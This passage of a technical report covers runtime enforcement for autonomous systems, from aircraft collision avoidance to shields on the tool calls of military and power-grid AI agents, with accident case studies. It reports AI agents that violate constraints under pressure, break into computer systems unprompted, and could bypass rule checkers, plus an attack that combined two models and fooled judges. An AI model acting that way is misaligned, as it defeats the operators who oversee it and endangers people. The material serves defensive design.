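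The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the recoverability condition almost literally. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software locates the aircraft with satellite and inertial navigation, builds a profile of the highest ground ahead, and constantly recalculates the path a recovery would follow. If that path would touch the profile, the system takes over. The aircraft then rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override the system.

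Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one test campaign, held before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service, included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in service. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both counts are undated and come from organisations that developed the system. They also leave out the crashes it failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They are still strong evidence that the method works, because one of the pilots saved was a student who had blacked out and could not have pulled up unaided.

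The F-35 has had the automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2019, and technicians were still maintaining its F-16 components in March 2026, as Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows. Avoiding ground collisions suits runtime assurance unusually well because terrain is fixed and mapped, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe.

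### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has flown with AI agents as the main controller. Its safety system monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they prepared the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, and the agents flew dogfights against crewed F-16s. Verifying the agents again after each change would have been impractical, so having a safety system that stayed the same was a great advantage.

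The flights do not show that the automatic limits would have been enough on their own. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed flight test on such aircraft, explains that the aircraft's systems confine experiments to a small part of the full flight envelope, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover the aircraft. The planners also intended to simulate every scenario before flying it. An operational drone would have no pilot on board, and its operators could not choose the scenarios it encountered.

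More recent work has moved closer to mission constraints. In the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme, engineers installed another company's autonomous agent on the X-62A and evaluated rules meant to keep such aircraft within limits set by operators, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of protective software for drones in cities. The software runs independently of the unverified autopilot, assesses risk during the flight, and can carry out a contingency plan automatically or through a pilot.

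### Enforcing rules on motion

Most formal enforcement tools handle events at fixed moments, but an aircraft or car can break a limit between two checks. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with hybrid automata, which combine a diagram of modes, such as "accelerate" and "cruise", with equations for continuous motion in each mode. The enforcer predicts the motion up to the next check. It can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one of its own at any moment.

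The test simulated a car that had to stay more than 10 metres behind another. The leading car travelled at 50 km/h, and the following car started 95 metres back with a faulty controller. Without enforcement, the controller's commands brought the car too close. With enforcement, the software made four changes:

- It delayed an order to accelerate from 1 second to 1.29 seconds, when the gap had grown to 100 metres.
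- It inserted an order to cruise at 5.22 seconds.
- It suppressed an order to accelerate at 9 seconds.
- It inserted an order to slow down at 10.67 seconds.

The gap was still about 56 metres when the run ended at 15 seconds. The software took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, enough time for the patrol drone to fly about 19 centimetres.

The method requires every permitted state to have at least one action leading to another permitted state, the same requirement that defines *W*. It also works only for types of hybrid automaton whose future states a program can calculate exactly, so a model of a drone in gusty wind would probably have to be simplified first. The evidence is one simulated run, and Sarwar and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware to future work.

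### Enforcing ethical rules

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, apply enforcement to a care robot for patients with diabetes. They wrote nine rules with four academic experts. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. For example, if a patient isn't ready at mealtime, the robot reminds them by default. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently, unless they are in REM sleep, in which case it leaves them alone and informs a nurse. The enforcer checks the current conditions, determines which action the rules require and overrides the robot's planned task.

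The enforcer chose the expected action in all 750 test cases, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. In further tests on artificial rulebooks with up to 1,200 clauses, the time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Evaluation is therefore fast enough with nine rules, but it might be too slow with a full set of rules of engagement.

The tests behind the perfect score supplied conditions such as "the patient is distressed" directly to the software, so they did not measure whether a robot can recognise distress. The expected actions also came from the rules themselves, so an error in a rule would not lower the score. In one exercise rule, for example, the exceptions take effect only in sequence, so the robot calls a nurse about a physical problem only if the patient has also done too few repetitions and has already received encouragement.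 If a patient finishes the repetitions but is in pain, the default applies and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe cases. They demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but without its time limits. They also acknowledge that an incomplete rulebook can leave a robot behaving unethically.

### How enforcement fails

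**Late switching** happens when the monitor underestimates how much room the fallback needs, as in the tailwind calculation. A fixed margin can avoid it by covering the worst approved conditions. With a 12 m/s wind towards the edge, the drone needs about 470 metres. But a 470-metre margin along every edge would stop the main controller from using almost a quarter of the 60 km² box. A monitor that uses the current wind and heading to recalculate the distance would waste less space, but it would need a good estimate of the wind.

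Wide margins cause **needless interventions**. In the test by Sarwar and colleagues, the enforcer slowed the car when the gap to the car ahead was 70 metres. The car was closing that gap at 5.5 m/s, and the enforcer's gentle braking, 1 m/s every second, would have needed only about 15 metres to match speeds. The enforcer could have waited until the gap was 25 metres. People who experience many needless interventions may learn to override the system, which is a good reason for Auto GCAS to wait until the last moment. Control can also switch back and forth between the main controller and the fallback if the main controller steers the drone towards the edge again as soon as it regains control. The usual fix is a second threshold for handing control back. For example, the fallback might take over when the drone is 318 metres from the edge and keep control until it is 600 metres inside.

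**A fallback that is unsafe in context** works as designed but creates another hazard in the circumstances. Pulling up keeps an F-16 from hitting a hillside but could send it into another aircraft above. Lockheed Martin and the US government have therefore combined Auto GCAS with a system that avoids mid-air collisions. Similarly, the patrol drone's turn away from the edge may cross a neighbour's path if forty drones share the box. ASTM requires an arbitrator when several monitors might recommend different fallbacks, but the arbitrator can only choose among the fallbacks that designers have provided, which may not include one for a situation they did not foresee.

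A monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller it supervises fails along with it. The 4 km satellite error described earlier would mislead the monitor as well, and the fallback would steer by the same false position. Auto GCAS is somewhat exposed to this too, since AFRL notes that it relies on GPS and a terrain database. The standard's input manager can catch crude errors by checking sensors against each other and against the laws of motion, since a drone flying at 40 m/s cannot move 4 km in one second.

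An attacker could shift the false position at only 1 m/s, which the drone's airspeed sensor and compass could not distinguish from a light wind. The error would exceed the 15-metre allowance after 15 seconds and reach 4 km after 67 minutes, within the drone's 90-minute window. To detect the shift, the monitor needs a source of position that the attacker does not control, such as a camera that matches the ground below to a stored map. Cloud would block the camera's view, so the drone would also need a rule for how long it may keep flying without such a source.

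## Constraining and testing agents built on language models

A monitor can supervise the patrol drone because the drone's autopilot has only a few kinds of command, such as a new heading or a weapon release. An agent built on a language model has far more. The model works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as databases, email, planning software or the controls of physical equipment. The agent receives orders in ordinary language and chooses which tools to use and which sources to consult. It may also keep notes between sessions and delegate parts of the task to other agents.

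Each of these freedoms makes the specification harder to write. The ten-strip model of the drone had 20 states, but nobody can list everything an agent might do with a search engine and a mailbox. Unlike the drone, whose sensors are fixed before take-off, an agent chooses what to read as it works, and it may mistake text in a document for an order. If it keeps notes, by week six it is no longer quite the agent that testers examined. A commander who tells it to "keep the northern route open" has set a goal without saying what the agent may do to achieve it.

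### The Pentagon's Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of such agents for military commanders. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles.

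The announcement also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That limit may apply only to the current version. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January AI strategy gave the project a wider scope, from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). The revised targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

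Engineers can easily enforce "does not strike" by withholding any tool that could order an attack, but "does not select" is harder to enforce. If the agents scan 400 vehicles and show the commander three, the commander makes the final choice, but the agents have already ruled out 397. A formula can require that a person picked every target on the strike list, but it cannot establish that the agents showed the commander the right three vehicles.

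### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing" of Agent Network. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Ulysse Richard and colleagues, August 2026) examines what such testing could establish. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test and that agents weaken all eight. The table sets out the assumptions in four groups, with ten claims that an assurance case might try to support instead.

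| Group | Established tests assume that | Agents weaken this because they | Claims to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can divide behaviour into classes, know the inputs, and know which tools and systems are connected | Devise new actions, choose their own sources and gain tools after approval | The mission has clear bounds; testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks good; software checks high-consequence actions against rules |
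| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, results stay valid until someone declares a change, and the objective is fixed | Turn small early differences into large ones, accumulate memory and reorder their priorities | Testers can tell real change from noise; they can trace its cause; corrections reach everything that depends on an error in time |
| Composition | Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Pass one another text that they write during the task | Testers have confirmed the results for the whole assembly; they can observe the links between agents; they can trace failures to their origin; they can detect new group behaviour |
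| Supervision | An operator can understand the system and intervene | Are opaque, work fast and delegate | None yet, because this needs studies of human operators |

The composition problem can be severe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

They conclude that public evidence does not support a broad claim about a whole system, such as "this agent is safe for planning". Four narrower claims may be supportable as methods mature:

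- The agent works within a bounded mission.
- Its whole sequence of steps is acceptable, as well as its final answer.
- Software enforces certain rules while it runs.
- Testers have measured how much its behaviour varies between runs.

These conclusions come from comparing documents with the known properties of agents. Richard and colleagues did not test any military systems, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps.

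### A reassignment that looks routine

In one of the study's five scenarios, an agent tracks military units across a theatre of operations and proposes new assignments as units finish tasks or suffer losses. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force goes into action, and leaves the force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts behaviour by type would put both proposals under "unit reassignment", test one example and pass the whole class.

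The narrower claims would separate the two cases. A bounded mission might let the agent reassign support units freely but combat units only when they are more than 24 hours from a planned action. A rule enforced at runtime could add

G (reassign → (not screening or approved)),

where "screening" means that the current plan gives this unit a screening task, and "approved" means that the commander has approved this particular move. The rule works only if software can read the plan. If the screening task appears only in a paragraph of written orders, a person or another language model has to extract it, and may miss it.

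Examining the whole sequence of steps would show whether the agent consulted the plan before proposing a move. An agent that never consulted it might still propose a harmless move by luck. Testers should rely more on the record of the agent's actions than on its explanations. Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised the false-positive rate of language-model judges by up to 90%.

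Testers also need to run the same situation many times from the same starting memory. If the agent proposes removing the screen in 3% of runs, a single trial has a 97% chance of missing the problem.

At 40 proposals an hour, the officer who approves them has 90 seconds for each, and less when the fighting intensifies. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the proposals are excellent or that the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. During an exercise, test staff could also insert a few deliberately bad proposals and count how many the officer catches.

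### When test evidence expires

Testers of ordinary software usually treat a result as valid until someone declares a change, but an agent with a memory can change without one being declared. In the study's maritime scenario, an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which it does not distinguish from observations. The agent's behaviour may change while the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

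Richard and colleagues propose that where evidence is unavailable, the remaining uncertainty should have defined expiry conditions and an owner. They describe the idea only briefly and don't work out a scheme. For the agent that reassigns units, an entry might look like this:

- **Claim:** it proposes moving a screening unit without warning the commander in fewer than about 1% of cases.
- **Evidence:** 300 independent runs without a failure, starting from an empty memory.
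- **Expiry:** after 90 days; after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools; when a new type of unit joins the force; or when the memory holds more than 30 days of notes.
- **Owner:** a named officer, who must suspend the agent if the evidence expires before anyone renews it.

The owner's duty to suspend the agent matters most. Without it, the agent would keep running on expired evidence.

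Fixed conditions catch only the changes that someone expected. To detect others, the study suggests keeping a frozen copy of the agent as tested and replaying a sample of live inputs through it. The comparison has to allow for normal variation. If the frozen copy gives different answers on 8 of 100 inputs when testers run it twice, 10 disagreements with the agent in service mean little, but 30 would suggest that the accumulated memory of the agent in service has changed its behaviour. Nobody has yet established how much change should trigger a new test, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue.

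Some military agents already change often. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank describes monitoring the agents, retraining them as needed and gradually giving them more independence. His headquarters reviews daily and weekly what they may do alone, although for now a human remains in the loop for all their work. Under an expiry scheme, each retraining would invalidate the earlier evidence for any task it might affect, so the command would need tests it can repeat quickly.

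### Rules on tool calls

Of the four narrower claims, the one about runtime rules is the easiest to demonstrate in code. A language model produces text, which affects the outside world only when other software reads it as a request, known as a tool call, and carries it out. An example is "open the breaker on line 14". A shield can check each call before the software carries it out, and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. The model can still write any text, but only calls that pass the check take effect.

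Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider. For an agent that arranges maintenance on a power grid and can disconnect lines, an engineer might write:

```
rule @no_permit
trigger
  open_breaker
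check
  !permit_in_force
enforce
  stop
end

rule @grid_not_secure
trigger
  open_breaker
check
  !survives_next_failure
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The permit rule stops the agent if no control engineer has issued a current permit for that line. The other rule checks by calculation whether the grid would still meet the N-1 rule without the line. If it would not, the decision goes to an engineer.

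The conditions need separate rules because AgentSpec applies a rule only when all its conditions are true. If an engineer put them in one rule, it would apply only when both the permit was missing and the grid was insecure. An agent with a valid permit could then disconnect the line even if that left the grid insecure.

If the agent has another tool that runs a whole switching plan, that tool might open the same breaker without triggering either rule, so the engineer needs a check on every way the agent can open the breaker. The function behind "permit_in_force" also has to look up the permit in the company's register, because the agent's statement that it has a permit doesn't prove that it does.

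Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. In a household robot test, the agent without the rules carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, with the highest rate, 79%, in the category for breaking and dropping things. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the rules in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken traffic laws or got stuck. The checks took only milliseconds.

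The results for an agent that writes and runs code were less clear-cut. It tried to run a program in 422 of 750 risky tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. If we leave out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the intended flaw, the proportion rises to 91%, in line with the paper's claim of more than 90%. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in a category for side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly. Wang and colleagues also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

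These rules were written by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that AgentSpec can block hazards its users already know about. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1, an older language model, wrote rules from examples, and the rules were then applied to new cases. For the household robot, about 96% of the actions these rules blocked were risky, but the rules caught only 71% of the risky actions. In the driving test, where o1 had no examples, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. A grid operator facing an unfamiliar hazard should expect results closer to these than to a perfect score.

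Rules can make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks on a tool call's details and the state of a database can raise task success, because they stop silent errors that the agent could not recover from. For example, if a check shows that a permit is for line 41 and not line 14, the grid agent can correct the mistake before any breaker opens.

### Harm from permitted calls

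Suppose the grid agent may also edit the work schedule, and may close a breaker once the schedule shows a job has finished. A crew is due to work on a line until 16:00. With a storm approaching, the operator tells the agent to restore as much capacity as possible. The agent changes the finish time to 14:00 and closes the breaker at 14:05. Each call passes its own checks, but together they send power to a line where people are working. Crews normally earth the line and lock its switches, partly to protect themselves if the schedule is wrong.

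A similar problem arises with data. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to query a database and update a project page on an outside service. Either call is acceptable alone, but a query followed by an update can send private records out of the organisation.

A rule about the history of the job would protect the crew:

G (close → ((not signed_on) S signed_off)).

The breaker may close only if the crew has signed off and nobody has signed on since, so changing the schedule no longer helps the agent. The sign-off must come through a channel that the agent cannot write to, such as the crew leader's own device. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the record of events and the monitor outside the agent, which it treats as untrusted. Its rules can require that the history behind a call include the necessary approval, even if several agents contributed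 to that history.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or changing a device's settings. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 recorded chains in which ordinary tool calls led to a harmful final step. On another collection, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. For banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

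The main weakness was that the logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so checking for "a payment without earlier approval" was in effect checking for any payment. A list of keywords would have given the same results. An early version also used "ack" as a keyword for approval, which matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

Even a correct alarm can come late. In the second collection, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of successful attacks, only at that call in 18%, and not at all in 30%. An alarm at the final call can still prevent harm if a shield holds the call until someone has checked it.

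Kekatos and colleagues propose a twelve-field format for future logs. They also found that rules about where information came from were easy to defeat if the rules accepted any text in the log. Accepting a value only from the lookup that produced it fixed the weakness they tested, without reducing detection or adding false alarms. For the grid agent, such a rule would accept the crew's sign-off record but not an email that mentions it.

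### Knowing the rules and obeying them

Rules of engagement contain many phrases that no tool-call check can settle, so armed forces also want to know whether the model interprets them correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories. The questions come from the US law-of-war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions from individual passages, and people checked the answers against the source.

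The paper reports testing 21 models, but its results table lists only 20. Most of them are small or old by late 2026 standards. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. With three options per question, guessing would score about 33%. Models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. Six models refused to answer some questions, but none refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Johns and colleagues count refusals as failures because an officer may need the answer.

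One sample question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the civilian harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by recalling this rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, but the patrol drone's fifth order requires that judgement.

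The questions also supply all the facts, whereas an agent in the field has to find them, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it. Each question tests a single decision, but errors accumulate over a series of decisions. An agent that chose correctly 95.4% of the time, with independent errors, would make 20 decisions without a mistake only 39% of the time. Johns and colleagues say that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* makes a similar criticism of fixed question sets, and recommends testing models as armed forces test junior staff officers, on how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. It also found that only about 2% of recent studies that benchmark language models concern defence.

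A model may also break a rule that it recognises. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which many leading models violated constraints under pressure to achieve a result, and newer models were not reliably safer. Help Net Security reports that in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into Australian government computers, although nobody had told them to attack anything.

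An instruction such as "never open a breaker without a permit" gives weak protection if it appears only in the text the model reads. A checker that screens each tool call can enforce the rule even when the model doesn't follow the instruction, but only if the agent cannot bypass the checker. An agent that operates a power grid should have no password or network connection that lets it control a breaker without going through the checker, and no permission to edit the checker's rules.

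## Preparing for situations the constraints leave out

A checker on an agent's tool calls can enforce only the rules that someone has written. Some situations fit none of those rules, and others fit a rule written for a different situation. Official inquiries into four accidents describe how this happens and what engineers changed afterwards.

### Patriot batteries and a friendly aircraft

In March 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Kuwait were there to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Patriot computer recognised these partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to answer an electronic identification signal, known as IFF (identification friend or foe). In simplified form, the rule was

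(missile_profile and not IFF_reply) → hostile.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado descended towards its base with an IFF fault that its crew didn't know about. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the descent matched a missile battery's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the battery's computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

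Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two of the 11 engagements therefore hit friendly aircraft, or about 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. If even one sortie in 1,000 had produced a silent track with a missile-like profile, there would have been 41 such tracks.

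The British inquiry recommended criteria based on the weapons Iraq actually had. The commander who reviewed it also recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors and more control for Patriot operators, whose protocol had been largely automatic.

### Backup relays in the 2003 blackout

A protective relay disconnects a power line when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit through a tree. Many relays divide the voltage *V* by the current *I*. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the result falls. A backup relay waits about a second in case another relay clears the fault first. Its rule might be

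G (H≤1 (*V*/*I* < 100 ohms) → disconnect).

A badly overloaded line can produce the same reading. Suppose a line at 199 kV normally carries 800 amperes, which gives 249 ohms. If the current rises to 1,900 amperes and the voltage drops by 10%, the result is 94 ohms, and the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. (This example leaves out the timing difference between voltage and current, which real relays also use.)

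A backup relay responded to an overload as if it were a fault and disconnected the Sammis-Star line in Ohio at 16:05:57 on 14 August 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Three other major lines had already sagged into trees that afternoon, and a failed alarm system had left the local utility's staff unaware of the danger. Power from the lost line shifted to neighbouring lines, where more relays responded to overloads in the same way. The resulting cascade cut power to about 50 million people. The industry's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, concluded that the installed protection could hardly have stopped the cascade after Sammis-Star was lost.

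The relays spread the blackout but didn't start it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power as the causes, and reports a recommendation that one body write and enforce reliability rules. The industry adopted a loading test for the relays, under which a backup relay must not disconnect a line at 150% of its emergency rating, even if the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal. If the line in the example has an emergency rating of 1,500 amperes, the threshold must be below about 75 ohms. The relay would then keep the line connected during the overload, but it would also detect fewer distant faults.

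### Wind farms in South Australia

Wind turbines can ride through a brief voltage dip, but repeated dips strain them. Many wind farms in South Australia therefore had a setting that cut their output after a certain number of dips within two minutes. On 28 September 2016, two tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the resulting faults caused six dips. Nine wind farms reduced their output, eight of them because of this setting. AEMO, the market operator, found in its own inquiry, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), that the state lost 456 MW of generation in less than seven seconds.

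More power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to make up the shortfall, which overloaded the link between the states. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, a protection scheme disconnected the link. The remaining generators could not meet demand, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

AEMO had not known about the dip limits, so it could not plan for them. According to InDaily (2016), the limits ranged from three to six dips, and one farm with a higher limit stayed in service throughout. The turbines were not defective. AGL, which owned some of them, said they had performed as designed and in line with their licences. Within days AEMO began planning for the loss of several wind farms at once, and capped their output until their owners had raised the limits.

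### Voltage control in Spain and Portugal

The voltage on a power network depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. For example, if a plant producing 1,000 MW absorbed 200 Mvar of reactive power, it would absorb only 100 Mvar when its output halved, and the voltage would rise even if it was already too high.

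On 28 April 2025, the grid met the N-1 rule in that morning's calculations, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Around midday, operators in Spain and France damped two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also pushed voltages up. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page European report, describes what followed:

1. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power.
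2. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW with it.
3. At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 MW elsewhere.
4. At 12:33:19, the Iberian grid began to lose step with the rest of Europe, and it collapsed seconds later.

Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage further. More than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the investigators, finds no single root cause. Some conventional plants provided less voltage support than the rules required, and some generators had protection settings that disconnected them too early. Staff had to connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58% of the reactor capacity,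 and there was no time to connect the rest.

Spain had no rule requiring renewable plants to respond to voltage. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy go further, saying the plants were not legally allowed to do so. Spain changed the procedure in June 2025, and Bialek (2026) reports that the system operator has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. The European investigators also recommend automatic reactors and a wider gap between the highest normal voltage and the level at which generators disconnect. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid, according to the final report, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

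### What went wrong with the rules

The Patriot rule misclassified a friendly aircraft. Engineers could have found this fault before the war by testing the rule on recorded flights of friendly aircraft with their IFF replies removed. The Ohio relay protected its own line correctly, but many relays following the same rule brought down the network. Testing a single relay would not reveal this, so engineers have to simulate the relays together. In South Australia the operator didn't know about a limit in someone else's equipment, which is a reason to require owners to disclose such settings before they connect to the grid.

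Spain's missing rule is the hardest of these faults to find, because a tool that checks formulas for conflicts can't check one that was never written. Engineers have to start from the danger instead, for example by asking what equipment lowers the voltage when it rises quickly and whether any rule requires that equipment to act.

All four accidents involved fixed automatic rules, not learned systems, and in the Patriot case people made the decision to fire. The accidents are good evidence of how rules leave gaps, but they don't show how a neural network would behave in the same gaps or how often it would fail. Learned systems may also be harder to repair. The wind farm owners could raise one number, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody set individually.

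### Monitoring the assumptions

A guarantee no longer holds if one of its assumptions fails, so engineers should list the assumptions behind each constraint and monitor them as well as the constraint itself. The table gives examples.

| Constraint | Assumption | Check during operation | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stays inside its box | Satellite signals are genuine | Compare the position with a camera match to a stored map | Stop relying on satellite position |
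| Drone fires only on a fresh authorisation | The scene has not changed since the officer saw it | Compare the people and vehicles near the target with the approved picture | Cancel the authorisation |
| Grid stays within its limits after any one failure | Generators provide the voltage support they owe | Compare each plant's reactive power with its instruction | Recalculate with the measured values |

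The last check is worthwhile because an operator may plan as if every generator will comply with its obligations, as the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica (2025) said its daily calculations always do. Suppose an operator needs 800 Mvar of absorption and has instructed ten plants to be ready to provide 100 Mvar each. It would expect to have 200 Mvar to spare. If every plant delivers only 70%, it is 100 Mvar short. A program that added up the measured values could report this hours before the voltage rose.

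Monitors also need the right timescale. The final report on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, in a section reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), states that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Under European incident rules, an overvoltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the one that brought down the grid didn't qualify. That threshold is meant for classifying incidents afterwards, and an operator who used it for a live alarm would have received no warning.

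### Detecting unfamiliar conditions and taking over

Nobody can list every assumption, so engineers also want software that detects inputs unlike anything in its training or tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, compares detectors that score how unfamiliar each picture is. On a large photo classifier, the best add-on detectors scored an unfamiliar picture higher than a familiar one about 95% of the time when the two were plainly different. This fell to slightly under 80% when the unfamiliar objects resembled the training categories, while guessing would give 50%. Newer detectors may do better, but the difficult cases are the ones that matter for the drone, because an ambulance of an unfamiliar design looks much like an ordinary van.

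False alarms also add up. A detector that checks the scene once a second makes 5,400 checks in a 90-minute flight. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise five or six false alarms in that time. The drone could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but it would then respond later to real ones too.

People sometimes miss warning signs that are available to them. The Australian Energy Regulator found in its *Fact sheet* that the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had not taken all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions before the 2016 South Australian blackout. AEMO has since tightened its monitoring of changes in weather warnings.

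Once software has detected a problem, it can hand control to a person only if

detection time + takeover time + time to act < time until harm.

In a driving simulator, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. South Australia lost about half its wind generation in under seven seconds. In Spain, the grid fell out of step with Europe's 22 seconds after the loss of the transformer near Granada. That is too little time for someone to diagnose the problem and switch a reactor, so protection against such events has to be automatic.

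Even when people have time, they may not use it well. The Patriot crew had a minute, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some aircraft-tracking skills atrophy. People expected to take over need regular practice with false alarms and unfamiliar cases.

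### Choosing a fallback for the drone

The drone's designers have to decide in advance what it does when a monitor reports a broken assumption. The figures in the table are for a drone that flies at 40 metres per second and starts from the middle of its box, 6 km from base.

| Fallback | Useful when | Dangerous when | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
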